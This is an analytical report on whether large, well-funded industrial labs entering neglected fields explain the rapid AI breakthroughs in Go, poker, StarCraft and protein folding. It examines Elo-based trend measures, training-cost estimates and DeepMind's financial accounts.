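# Industrial teams entering neglected research fields, and the speed of AI progress

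## What is the claim, and how can it be tested?

Between 2015 and 2020, computer programs reached or passed the level of top human players in Go, poker and the video game StarCraft II, and came close to laboratory accuracy in predicting the shapes of proteins. People had been working on these problems for decades, mostly with slow results. One explanation for the sudden success is that large, well-paid teams with big computing budgets had entered fields where most of the work had been done by small academic groups and hobbyists. If that is right, the speed of progress in those years is good evidence of what happens when a neglected problem gets funding, but much weaker evidence of how fast AI progresses once many companies are already funding it.

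DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, made the breakthrough in Go, a board game that researchers long regarded as the hardest of the classic games for a computer. Its program AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described this win as a decade ahead of expectations. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one. In poker, Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professionals at the two-player no-limit game in 2017, and Pluribus, which the same group developed with Facebook, beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019. In December 2018 DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional 5–0 at StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular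 shapes, and since 1994 a blind test named CASP has measured every two years how well computers predict the shape from the chain. In November 2020 the organisers announced, in CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020), that DeepMind's AlphaFold had matched laboratory accuracy on about two thirds of the test proteins.

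The *human range* at a task is the span of performance from a beginner to the best human. In Go it runs from 30 kyu, the rank of someone who has just learned the game, through the amateur dan ranks to ninth professional dan. A *traversal* is the passage of AI performance through that range, measured in years. (Protein prediction has no traversal, because predictions are judged against laboratory experiments, not human predictors.) An *entrant* is a company or laboratory that starts work in a field where it had no earlier record. A *neglected field* is one that had few people and little money relative to what later proved useful. This definition depends on hindsight, so the label is easy to apply after a jump has happened.

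### How long the crossing took

Interest in traversals of the human range goes back to an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has long warned of sudden AI progress. He argued that on any objective scale, the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee, so a steadily improving machine should pass through the human range almost at once. Scott Alexander summarises the argument in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017).

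The record from games looks different. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, found that chess programs needed about four decades to get from beginner level past the world champion, and backgammon programs about two. Katja Grace did this work at AI Impacts, a research group that collects historical evidence on technological progress, and her colleagues have since added other tasks. AI Impacts gives these durations:

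| Task | Part of the human range | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner to superhuman | around 50 years |
| Go | beginner to superhuman | over 30 years |
| StarCraft | beginner to high professional | about 21 years |
| Image classification (ImageNet) | untrained to trained human | 3 years |

The chess figure is a decade longer in the second account than in the first, which suggests how uncertain the endpoints are. For Go, Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, puts the start of the crossing at some point before 1987 and the end in 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world. The start date is an informed guess because early programs did not play in human tournaments and so had no ratings. The estimates come from the person who wrote one successful Go program and from a Go wiki. The first Go program dates from 1968, so the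 crossing could have taken anywhere from 30 years to nearly 50.

The StarCraft estimate is even shakier. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) starts in 1998, when the game was released, because private conversations with people who write StarCraft bots gave the impression that a bot could beat a new player from the outset. It ends with AlphaStar's win over Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, who finished around 13th in that season's professional standings, so it covers the time to reach "high professional" level rather than to beat the best human. How good AlphaStar was also depends on whether a program is allowed to issue commands faster than a person can. The 21 years also span two games, since the starting point is from the original StarCraft and the end point is from its sequel.

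None of these totals shows how the pace of progress varied over the period. For example, two games could each have taken thirty years. In one, programs improved by the same amount every year. In the other, they covered half the distance in the first 28 years and the rest in the last two, just after a well-funded laboratory started working on the game. The totals are the same, but only the second game is puzzling.

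Go resembles the second game, at least on Alexander's telling. In 1997 the best program, Handtalk, won a prize of NT$250,000 for beating an 11-year-old child who had given it a head start of eleven stones. In September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in an even game, and six months later AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol. But beating a professional is a threshold, and even steady progress crosses a threshold on one particular day. In a written discussion of the same history with Cotra and Yudkowsky in September 2021, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that Go programs had been gaining about one stone a year since 1980 and had reached four or five amateur dan by 2012. On that account the programs of 2015 were already far up the range of playing strength, and citing six months exaggerates the jump about as badly as citing thirty years hides it. A better test would use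 a measure of strength with a rate of progress, so that a new result can be compared with what the old rate would have produced.

### Measuring a jump

For games the usual measure is the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo designed for chess players. If player A stands *d* points above player B, the system predicts that A will score on average

$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

points per game, counting a win as one and a draw as a half. Equal ratings give 0.5, a lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, and a lead of 400 about 0.91. After each game both ratings move a little, upward for the player who did better than the formula predicted and downward for the other. Only the gaps mean anything, since the zero point is arbitrary. For Go, Silver and colleagues equated a gap of 230 points, or a 79 percent chance of winning, with roughly one amateur dan rank on KGS, an online Go server. That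 is also roughly one *stone*, a unit that originally meant the handicap of one extra stone for the weaker player.

Under this formula, odds multiply along a chain of opponents, so one can compare players who never met. Grace used this property to date superhuman Go. An AlphaGo version from October 2017 won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie in May. Three games against Ke Jie are too few to prove that the May version was the better player, but if it would have won more than 11 percent of a long series against him, the October version would have won more than half.

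The chain is least reliable where one side nearly always wins. A program that wins 99 games in 100 is rated about 800 points above its opponent, and one that wins 999 in 1,000 about 1,200 points above, so a handful of games can shift the estimate by hundreds of points. Silver and colleagues dealt with this partly by giving AlphaGo's opponents four free moves at the start. Christiano added that ratings based on a program's games against closely related programs tend to overstate the gaps between the strongest ones.

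Yudkowsky also worried that someone could choose a unit in hindsight that made AlphaGo look predictable, and that stones might be such a unit. Christiano answered that he was using "stone" for a fixed Elo gap, and that the graph behind his trend predated AlphaGo. His answer seems adequate for Go, but the worry is sound in general and is a good reason to prefer measures that a field had settled on before the entrant arrived.

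Once performance can be measured, the size of a jump can be expressed in years. Following AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, this report divides the gain in performance since the last data point by the earlier yearly rate of progress, then subtracts the years that passed.

$$\text{years ahead of trend} = \frac{\text{gain}}{\text{earlier yearly rate}} - \text{years elapsed}$$

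Suppose the best program for a board game was rated 2,000 Elo in 2010, after years of gaining 50 points a year, and an entrant produces a program rated 2,600 in 2014. The 600-point gain would have taken twelve years at the old rate but took four, so the entrant is eight years ahead of trend. If the earlier rate had been 40 points a year, the same program would be eleven years ahead, and at 75 it would be four. The result therefore depends on which trend the researcher chooses. AI Impacts' researchers generally fitted a straight line or an exponential by judgment, and started a new, faster trend only after two quick advances in a row.

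A *discontinuity* is an advance that puts a measure many years ahead of its earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) sets the threshold at ten years for a "moderate" discontinuity and a hundred for a "large" one. Chess is a useful comparison for Go, and the best chess program's rating on the Swedish computer chess list shows no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018. However, a ten-year threshold is coarse for games. If progress in a game took thirty years, an advance eight years ahead of trend would skip about a quarter of that time and still not count as a discontinuity. Christiano's estimates put AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, close to the threshold, rising from about five years ahead of trend to about ten during a single conversation.

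The formula may give too little credit to an entrant that revives a stalled field. If a field stalls for a long time and then makes up all the lost ground at once, the gain divided by the rate equals the years elapsed, so the formula gives zero years ahead of trend. The writer Gwern Branwen made a version of this point in a comment that Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that the older kind of Go program had stopped improving before AlphaGo arrived, and that a trend line drawn straight through the stall makes AlphaGo's gain look like ordinary progress.

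### Christiano's claim

Christiano argued that a laboratory could make a lot of progress in Go quickly because "there was extremely little investment in playing better go". He noted that even the AlphaGo prototype had taken far more engineering effort than any previous attempt at the game. He also proposed a general rule that fast local progress is most common in areas that have not yet received much attention.

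The mechanism behind this is ordinary economics. At any moment, a field has a stock of possible improvements, each requiring some labour and computing. In a crowded field, somebody makes each improvement about when it becomes worth the expense, so the record rises gradually. When only a few graduate students and hobbyists work on a problem, a backlog builds up of improvements that a company could easily fund. An entrant with a hundred times the budget can then make many of them in two or three years, which from outside looks like a sudden breakthrough. The entrant doesn't need to be cleverer than the people who were there before.

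Christiano and Yudkowsky were arguing about how the arrival of very powerful AI would go. As Alexander reports the debate, Christiano expects a gradual "takeoff", by which he means that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In that case governments and companies would see the change coming and could test weaker systems before stronger ones existed. Yudkowsky expects something much more abrupt, with little warning, and names AlphaGo and AlphaFold among his examples of abrupt progress. Christiano does not accept them as evidence about the future, because so few people were competing to fill in the steps between. With trillions of dollars going into AI, he would expect far fewer AlphaGos. (He is not certain of any of this; Alexander puts his chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.)

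The jump in Go supports opposite forecasts depending on its cause. If neglect produced it, a crowded field should progress smoothly, and AlphaGo is little evidence about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. If the cause was a new idea that would have produced as large a jump in a well-funded field, then investment does not ensure smooth progress. Yudkowsky and Christiano describe this as a difference between "innovation" and "industry". Christiano's view is that innovations start small, when few people care, and have become industries with many firms and fairly predictable returns by the time they matter enough to change the world. The danger in this position is that its defenders can declare any field that jumps to have been neglected.

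### Three versions, and four rivals

"Investment" covers several things that a laboratory can buy, and the claim means something different for each.

In the headcount version, the number of people mattered most. A field with a few part-time researchers gained twenty full-time ones, who could try many more ideas in a year. In the computing version, the staff hardly mattered, and the entrant's advantage was that it could train larger networks, run more experiments and play on more machines than anyone else in the field. The strongest AlphaGo that Silver and colleagues tested for their 2016 paper ran on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips, and it won 77 percent of its games against the version that ran on a single machine. In the organisation version, an industrial laboratory uses the same people and chips better. It can keep engineers and scientists on one program with one goal for several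 years, whereas a university group has to produce separate papers and loses its students when they graduate.

One of these can hold where another fails. Grace noted that each doubling of hardware added only 30 to 60 Elo points in chess. At that rate, a gain of 600 points would take ten to twenty doublings, or roughly a thousand to a million times as much computing. A large chip budget would do little for programs of that type, and an entrant would have to win by other means. Neural networks may well gain more from added computing, in which case the computing version could hold for Go in 2016 and fail for chess in 1990.

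Against all three versions stand causes that have nothing essential to do with who entered:

- New algorithms may have done the work, since AlphaGo joined deep neural networks to the tree search that earlier programs already used, and the combination might have succeeded in anybody's hands.
- Chips were getting cheaper every year, so some team was likely to be able to afford the necessary computing at around that time.
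- Data had accumulated, including the archive of games on KGS from which AlphaGo's first network learned its moves, using 30 million positions.
- Self-play, in which a program learns from games against itself, supplied AlphaGo with another 30 million positions on top of the human ones, each from a different game, and the version of October 2017 trained by self-play alone.

These are hard to separate from the effect of money, because money buys most of them. Thirty million games of self-play take a great deal of computing, and the people who look for new algorithms draw salaries. But some of the ingredients were available to others. Before AlphaGo, other research groups had already trained networks to predict expert moves in Go, and the best of them reached 44.4 percent accuracy, against 57.0 percent for DeepMind's. That could mean that the idea was already circulating and DeepMind only paid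 to carry it further, which would favour Christiano. It could equally mean that the academic groups were a year or two from the same result, in which case DeepMind's money brought it forward by very little.

A single case cannot settle this. In AlphaGo, the entrant, the algorithm, the chips, the data and the self-play all arrived at the same time. Comparing cases can tell us more because the claim implies four predictions, though its three versions do not imply them equally.

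1. *Jumps follow entry.* A measure should stay near its old trend until an entrant arrives and leave it within a few years. A jump with no entrant counts against every version, and so does a well-funded entry that leads nowhere. If headcount is what matters, larger teams should produce larger jumps. If it is computing, the advantage should shrink when the same program has to train and play on modest hardware.

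2. *Small teams rarely get there first.* The headcount version is the most exposed here, and Libratus, from a university group, is an awkward case for it at once. The computing version can accommodate a small team that had the use of a very large machine. The organisation version can accommodate a small team that worked like a company, though someone would need to show that it did so without reasoning backwards from its success.

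3. *Well-funded fields do not jump.* Where many rich groups already compete, a newcomer should find the cheap improvements gone. The smooth record in chess is the kind of evidence that fits, provided that chess really did receive much more effort than Go. The organisation version makes a weaker prediction than the other two, because a field can have plenty of money and still spend it through hundreds of small, separate grants. A jump in such a field would refute the headcount version and leave the organisation version standing.

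4. *Earlier money would have worked earlier.* If Go was waiting for twenty engineers, then twenty engineers in 2005 should have produced something like AlphaGo well before 2016. The organisation version implies much the same. On the computing version the answer depends on the price of chips, since a budget that was ample in 2015 bought far less ten years before, and there is some date before which no plausible sum would have been enough. If the missing piece was an idea that nobody had yet had, the engineers of 2005 would have built a faster and more expensive version of the programs that already existed.

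## How large were the industrial teams and budgets?

To test the headcount and computing versions of the claim, we need to know how many people and chips each laboratory used, but the figures are incomplete. No laboratory has published the full cost of AlphaGo, AlphaStar, AlphaFold or any similar program. Most of the dollar amounts that people cite are outsiders' estimates of the *final-run cost*, the price of the computing for the last, successful training run.

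The *project cost* is everything a laboratory spent to get the result, including salaries and the computing used in failed experiments. It can be many times larger than the cost of the final training run. OpenAI trained OpenAI Five, its program for the team video game Dota 2, over ten months and kept changing the design during training. Its engineers then trained a new copy from scratch with the finished design. This took two months and about a fifth of the computing, and the copy won 98 percent of its games against the original. An estimate based only on the second run would leave out most of OpenAI's spending on computing and all of its spending on salaries.

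In the table below, a GPU is a graphics chip and a TPU is a chip that Google designed for neural networks. The author lists and chip counts come from the developers' own papers, except for AlphaGo Zero's TPU count, which outsiders inferred. The prices are rough estimates that multiply chip-hours by public rental rates, or by a round $1 an hour for the GPUs used for AlphaGo and AlphaFold 1.

| Program | Named authors | Years of work | Chips for training | Final run at rental prices | Strong earlier academic or hobby program |
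|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | 20 | about 2 | 50 GPUs for about 4 weeks | about $35,000, without the self-play games | Crazy Stone: one main programmer, about 10 years |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | 17 | about 1 more | about 2,000 to 6,400 TPUs, 64 GPUs | $1m to $3m for 3 days; $4m to $35m for 40 days | Crazy Stone, by then far behind AlphaGo |
| AlphaFold 1 (2018) | 19 | 2 to 3 | 8 GPUs for 5 days per network | about $1,000 per network | RaptorX-Contact: 5 authors |
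| OpenAI Five (2019) | 25 | about 2½ | 256 GPUs and 128,000 processor cores in mid-2018 | about $9m | None of note; the game came with scripted opponents |
| AlphaStar (2019) | 42 | about 3 | 384 TPUs for 44 days | about $3m | Bots for the first StarCraft, many by one hobbyist or student |
| AlphaFold 2 (2020) | 34 | about 2 more | 16 TPUs for about 11 days | about $34,000 | trRosetta: 6 authors |
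| DeepNash (2022) | 34 | unpublished | about 1,000 TPU units, duration unpublished | no estimate | Probe: one hobbyist |

DeepNash is DeepMind's program for Stratego, a board game in which players cannot see the identity of each other's pieces. RaptorX-Contact and trRosetta came from university groups working on protein structure.

The number of named authors is the only measure of team size available for every program, and it can be too high or too low. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) credits 17 people, including Hassabis, who was running the whole company, and Fan Hui, the professional player who had lost to the first AlphaGo. Neither is likely to have spent the year writing code. But author lists also leave out the Google engineers who designed the TPU and the staff who kept the data centres running. For AlphaStar, they also leave out employees of Blizzard, the game's publisher,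 who built the software that let outside programs play it.

Headcounts also leave out how long people worked. Rémi Coulom had been developing Crazy Stone for about ten years when AlphaGo appeared. Twenty people working for two years put in at most forty person-years, so a team twenty times the size of Coulom's may have done only four times the work, depending on how much of those ten years he spent on the program. Other people were also writing Go programs in that period, and the total for the field should include their work. DeepMind therefore differed most from the rest of computer Go in the number of people working on one program at the same time. This matters for the headcount version because ten people working on separate programs probably each have to solve many of the same problems.

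The chip column varies even more. AlphaGo's networks trained on 50 GPUs for three weeks to learn from human games, a day to improve through self-play, and a week to train a second network that judged positions. That is about 35,000 GPU-hours, excluding the computing that generated the 30 million self-play games for the second network. A well-equipped university department could have afforded 35,000 GPU-hours. AlphaGo Zero used far more. The two AlphaFold programs used so little computing in their final runs that a shortage of chips for those runs cannot have held the academic groups back, though a shortage of chips for experiments might have.

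A game program needs chips first for training and then for playing, and people often confuse the two. Silver and Hassabis report that the version of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui ran on 176 GPUs, the version that beat Lee Sedol on 48 TPUs, and AlphaGo Zero on 4. Modern Descartes' *AlphaGo Zero* (2017), a technical analysis on a programmer's blog, criticized the press for focusing on those 4 TPUs and ignoring the roughly 2,000 that had generated the training games. Playing Go at that level came to need far fewer chips, but training a program to do it took more computing power.

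### From chip-hours to dollars

Most public estimates multiply chip-hours by the price at which a cloud company rents the chip to customers. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) treats that price as an upper bound, because it includes the cloud company's profit. For a laboratory that buys its own chips, Epoch AI spreads the purchase price over the chip's working life:

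$$\text{hardware cost} = \frac{\text{hours of training}}{\text{hours of working life}} \times \text{number of chips} \times \text{price per chip}$$

If a laboratory pays $10,000 for a GPU and replaces it after two years, the lifetime that Epoch AI assumes, the GPU costs 57 cents for each of those 17,520 hours. The V100, a common GPU for AI work in the late 2010s, draws at most 0.25 kilowatts, so electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour adds at most 2.5 cents an hour. Cloud companies were renting out V100s for around $2.50 to $3 an hour, four or five times as much. Some of the difference pays for buildings, cables, maintenance and idle time, which an owner also has to pay for, but an owner doesn't pay the cloud company's margin.

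Google is an unusual case because it both owns its chips and rents them to customers. Epoch AI notes that Google may pay less per TPU-hour than its customers do, but that it first had to pay to develop several generations of the hardware. An estimate for a single program leaves out that development cost. The cost of a run to Google also depends on how else it could have used the chips. If they would have sat idle, the run added little expense beyond electricity. If customers were waiting to rent them, Google gave up that rent, and the list price is roughly the true cost.

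### The AlphaGo Zero estimate

The best-known figure in this area, $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, comes from *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018), an essay on a personal website. DeepMind's paper did not give the number of machines that generated the training games, so the essay derives it from other numbers. The steps for the shorter of the paper's two runs, which lasted three days, are as follows.

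1. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in 72 hours. At an assumed average of 211 moves a game, that makes about 1.03 billion moves.
2. Each move took about 0.4 seconds of thinking. One machine could therefore make 72 × 3,600 ÷ 0.4 = 648,000 moves in the 72 hours.
3. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 1,595 machines working in parallel.
4. With four TPUs in each machine, the total is 6,380 TPUs.
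5. Google was renting out TPUs for $6.50 an hour in March 2018. For 6,380 of them over 72 hours, the bill is $2.99 million.

The 64 GPUs and 19 ordinary processors that updated the network add very little to this. The whole calculation fits in one line:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{games} \times \text{moves per game} \times \text{seconds per move}}{3600} \times \text{chips per machine} \times \text{hourly price}$$

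The total rent does not depend on the length of the run, because a laboratory that spread the same games over twice as many days would need half as many machines.

DeepMind's longer run lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games, using a network with twice as many layers. The essay assumes that this doubled the time per move from 0.4 to 0.8 seconds, and estimates that the run cost $35.4 million. That is about twelve times the cost of the short run, because there were six times as many games and each move took twice as long. On these assumptions, the longer run used about 1,400 machines, slightly fewer than the short run.

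The weakest input is the number of chips per machine. The AlphaGo Zero that played matches is well documented as using four TPUs, but a program generating millions of practice games could easily have used fewer. The blog Modern Descartes had made the same kind of calculation three months earlier, assuming one TPU per game. Five million games of 250 moves, at 0.4 seconds a move, take 500 million seconds, or nearly 6,000 days. Fitting that into three days requires about 2,000 TPUs. The blog says that Aja Huang, a member of the AlphaGo team, confirmed this number. That confirmation is second-hand, but the estimate of 6,380 TPUs has no comparable support, so 2,000 is the better figure. At $6.50 per TPU per hour, it lowers the estimated cost of the three-day run to about $940,000.

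The same correction cuts the estimated cost of the 40-day run from $35.4 million to $8.8 million. If the deeper network also needed only 0.4 seconds a move, the estimate would halve to $4.4 million. The average length of a game matters much less, since using 211 moves rather than 250 changes the result by less than a fifth.

The hourly price is doubtful too. In early 2018, Google charged $6.50 an hour for a board of second-generation TPUs. DeepMind's AlphaZero paper, which appeared two months after AlphaGo Zero, describes self-play on first-generation TPUs, which Google did not rent out. AlphaGo Zero probably used the older chips for self-play too, in which case the essay's estimate is based on the price of a newer, faster chip.

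A different method also gives a much lower result. Epoch AI estimated the final-run cost of 124 systems from the amount of computing each had used and the general trend in GPU prices. AlphaGo Zero is far above the trend for its time, but the most expensive system on the list is Minerva, a Google language model from 2022, at $3.27 million. The estimate for AlphaGo Zero must therefore be lower than that, and less than a tenth of the essay's figure. Epoch AI warns that any single estimate could be several times too high or too low, but even so, $35 million looks like the top of the range. The essay offers that number as the price for an outsider to repeat the experiment. A rental price is right for that purpose, but it is a much weaker guide to what DeepMind spent.

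### AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

DeepMind's paper on AlphaStar describes twelve agents (separately trained copies that played against one another), each of which used 32 third-generation TPUs for 44 days, for a total of 405,504 TPU-hours. At the $8 an hour Google charged to rent one TPU (here, a board with eight processing cores), the final run comes to about $3.2 million. This figure excludes the ordinary processors that ran thousands of StarCraft matches at once. It is for the 2019 version, which reached the top league on the game's European server. The agents of the earlier version that beat Grzegorz Komincz in December 2018 had each trained for 14 days on 16 TPUs.

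In June 2018, OpenAI Five was training on 256 GPUs and 128,000 processor cores in Google's cloud, and most of the cores ran copies of Dota 2. OpenAI rented the cheapest class of machine, which Google can take back at any moment, for about one cent per core-hour, so the cores cost around $30,000 a day. Ten months at that rate comes to about $9 million, not counting the GPUs. The size of the system changed several times during the run, so this estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. It is still closer to what was actually paid than the AlphaGo Zero figure is, because OpenAI was a paying customer.

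Nine million dollars is a lot for a university group, but AlphaFold 2's final run cost less than one researcher's annual salary, and the final run of Pluribus, the six-player poker program, cost about $150. These low costs suggest that not every entrant won by spending more on computing, but they don't prove it, since a laboratory may have run hundreds of experiments before the one that worked.

### DeepMind's accounts

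The only audited figures are for DeepMind as a whole. Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research* explains that British law requires private companies above a certain size to file annual accounts. DeepMind's accounts show how it grew while it was developing AlphaGo, AlphaStar and AlphaFold.

| Year | Staff and related costs | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | £44.2m | at most £54m |
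| 2016 | £104.7m | about £124m |
| 2017 | about £200m | £302.2m |
| 2018 | £398m | £470.2m |
| 2019 | £468m | £476.6m |

The staff figures for the first two years come from the filing, as reported by Quartz, and the 2017 figure comes from eFinancialCareers (2019). Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* (2019) gives the 2017 loss and both figures for 2018. The 2019 staff costs come from The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m*, and the 2019 loss comes from Thomson's *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount* (2020). Business Insider (2017) reported a loss of £164 million for 2016, but that was the company's administrative expenses. DeepMind had £40.2 million of revenue that year, so its operating loss was about £124 million. The same article's £54 million for 2015 may also be expenses, so the table lists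 it as a maximum.

According to Quartz, "staff and related costs" covers travel, office hardware and software as well as pay, and presumably also the shares that employees receive. Even so, a tenfold rise in four years is large, and most of it came after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. DeepMind was much smaller when it built AlphaGo than when it built AlphaStar and AlphaFold 2.

DeepMind's losses are a poor guide to its spending, because its revenue came from other companies in the Alphabet group, which includes Google. Adding that revenue back to the loss puts total spending at roughly £357 million in 2017, £573 million in 2018 and £742 million in 2019. In 2019 the loss rose by just over 1 percent while spending on this measure rose by nearly 30 percent, because Alphabet was paying DeepMind more. In 2020 revenue tripled and DeepMind reported its first profit, about £44 million. DeepMind's *Directors'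 Report and Financial Statements* (2023), which covers 2022, says that the company charges the rest of the group its expenses plus a margin. Under that arrangement, DeepMind makes a profit however much it spends. Google also bore the cost of the earlier losses. Thomson reports that it waived a £1.1 billion loan to DeepMind in 2019.

DeepMind's accounts contain no breakdown by project, so they cannot show what share of these totals went to AlphaStar. The company was also working on health care, energy use and much basic research, and the same people moved between projects. David Silver, for example, is an author on the papers for AlphaGo, AlphaStar, both versions of AlphaFold and DeepNash. Dividing the total evenly among well-known results would include the cost of all the work that failed or never became famous. Failed experiments on the way to AlphaStar should count toward its cost, but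 an outsider cannot tell which ones they were.

Computing costs are even harder to trace. At the end of 2022, DeepMind owned IT equipment that had originally cost £709,000, and it had written off nearly all of that. The chips belonged to other parts of Alphabet, which also employed DeepMind's staff and charged it £594.5 million for them. A further £415 million of expenses that year presumably included computing, but the accounts do not itemise it. For 2016, Quartz found a "management service fee" of £41.1 million, about $54 million, which covered property and the running of computer systems for the entire company. At Google's list prices, the 40-day AlphaGo Zero run would have cost $35 million, two thirds of that year's fee. This is another sign that DeepMind paid far less than list price, although the comparison is loose because the run may have taken place in 2017.

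The accounts allow a rough estimate of what a team cost. The Standard put DeepMind's workforce at about 1,000 around the end of 2020, which implies that staff costs in 2019 were roughly £470,000 per employee. If all 34 people credited on the AlphaFold 2 paper had worked on it full time for two years, their time would have cost about £32 million. If they spent a third of their time on it on average, the cost would still be over £10 million, hundreds of times the rental price of the final run. The same calculation for AlphaStar gives at most about £59 million, or £20 million at a third of everyone's time, compared with about $3 million for the final run. AlphaGo's team cost less. Business Insider reported 700 employees in 2017, which implies just under £290,000 each, so twenty people working for two years would have cost at most £11 million or £12 million.

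These estimates are rough, but they suggest that AlphaGo, AlphaStar and AlphaFold each cost more in salaries than in computing for the final run. AlphaGo Zero is the most likely exception, if the higher estimates for its 40-day run are right. The figures for all of these programs still leave out the computing used in experiments before the final run. OpenAI Five's ten months of training used five times as much computing as training the finished design from scratch. If that ratio held for AlphaFold 2, computing would still be a trivial part of its cost. DeepMind would have had to use roughly 400 to 1,200 times as much computing as the final run for computing to cost as much as staff.

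## Did DeepMind's resources cause the jump in Go?

Before DeepMind took up Go in 2014, computer Go was the work of individuals and small university groups. In 2013, Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* listed fourteen of the better-known programs. Nine of them, including Zen, Crazy Stone and The Many Faces of Go, were each written by one or two people, and university groups wrote the other five.

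Go programs improved by about one stone a year on most of the records Grace could find, though unevenly. In the Ing challenge, where the year's best program played strong teenagers for prize money, the handicap a program needed to win fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year. At another point it stayed the same for three years. Zen gained close to one dan a year on the KGS server after 2009.

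The big change in method came in 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom used in his program Crazy Stone. Such a program plays thousands of quick, partly random games from the current position to the end and counts how often each move leads to a win. It stores the positions it has reached in a growing tree and plays more of its later games along the branches that have won most often, while still trying some it has barely explored.

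*The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2012) puts the best of the older programs at 6 kyu on KGS, and Zen at 4 dan about five years after the new method appeared. That is a gain of nine ranks in five years, nearly double the usual pace of one rank a year, and no well-funded entrant was involved. So a new idea could speed up progress in Go without a large budget. The gain put programs four years ahead of trend, which is a rough measure of how much one very good idea helped in this field.

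Progress then slowed. Crazy Stone held 5 dan on KGS in January 2012 and had only reached 6 dan by March 2014. Programs beat ninth-dan professionals with a handicap of seven stones in 2009 and four stones in 2012. Crazy Stone won with four stones again in 2013, and Zen won with three in March 2016.

### What AlphaGo added

Monte Carlo programs had two weaknesses. A typical Go position has about 200 legal moves, against 37 in chess, so a search spends much of its time on bad moves. Nobody had a good formula for judging an unfinished position, either. Gelly and colleagues rated the best available formulas at beginner level.

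AlphaGo used neural networks for both problems. Its *policy network* estimated how likely an expert would be to play each move, so the search could concentrate on a few. Its *value network* estimated the chance of winning from a given position, and the search combined that estimate with the results of quick playouts. The search was still the Monte Carlo kind. DeepMind had no record in Go, but it had hired people who did. David Silver was a co-author of Gelly and colleagues' paper, and Coulom had helped to supervise the research of Aja Huang, another leading member of the AlphaGo team.

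Several groups were working on something like the policy network at the same time. In December 2014, *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014) described the network that predicted expert moves with 44.4 percent accuracy. Clark and Storkey, both at the University of Edinburgh, had it play without any search, and it consistently beat GNU Go, a program of the older type, and won some games against Fuego, a strong Monte Carlo program. In the same month, *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) reported 55 percent accuracy. Its network, also without search, was about as strong as a Monte Carlo program that examined two million positions per move. The second paper was an early result from DeepMind itself, since Silver and Huang were two of its four authors.

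Facebook's program, darkforest, is the best comparison with AlphaGo. According to *FML-based Prediction Agent and Its Application to Game of Go* (2017), Facebook started on it in May 2015, and Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu did most of the work. Their paper *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (2015) describes training a network on four GPUs in one machine to predict the next three moves instead of one. It played well after about two weeks of training. After several times that long, their networks predicted 57 percent of expert moves, the same as DeepMind's. Tian and Zhu used public collections of games, including the KGS archive, so DeepMind had no advantage in human data.

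Without search, darkforest's best network held 3 dan on KGS. With tree search and 44 GPUs it held 5 dan, which Tian and Zhu considered level with Zen and Crazy Stone. A version on 64 GPUs came third in the January 2016 KGS tournament, and they say it would have won without a time-management bug. In about eight months, two people had caught up with programs that others had been developing for up to ten years, though their program was still far behind AlphaGo.

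Darkforest had no value network, which probably explains much of the difference. The quality of the engineering also mattered. AlphaGo's move-picker took only two microseconds per move, and Tian and Zhu note that with this component and no deep network, AlphaGo already played at 3 dan on ordinary processors alone. Their own version predicted expert moves slightly more often than DeepMind's but took four to five microseconds, and darkforest played worse with it than with hand-written rules from Pachi, an open-source program.

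### What the chips contributed

Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo on machines of different sizes, with two seconds of computation time per move. The chip counts below are for playing, not training.

| Set-up | Processors | GPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One machine | 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| One machine | 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| One machine | 48 | 4 | 2,850 |
| One machine | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| Cluster | 428 | 64 | 2,937 |
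| Cluster | 764 | 112 | 3,079 |
| Cluster (the size that played Fan Hui) | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| Largest cluster | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

*AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) used these results to argue that people were giving the algorithms too much credit. Brundage pointed out that AlphaGo with one GPU was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. That version may have been no stronger than an experimental version of Zen that briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016, reportedly because its author had added neural networks. Running on the largest clusters raised the same AlphaGo program from amateur to professional strength.

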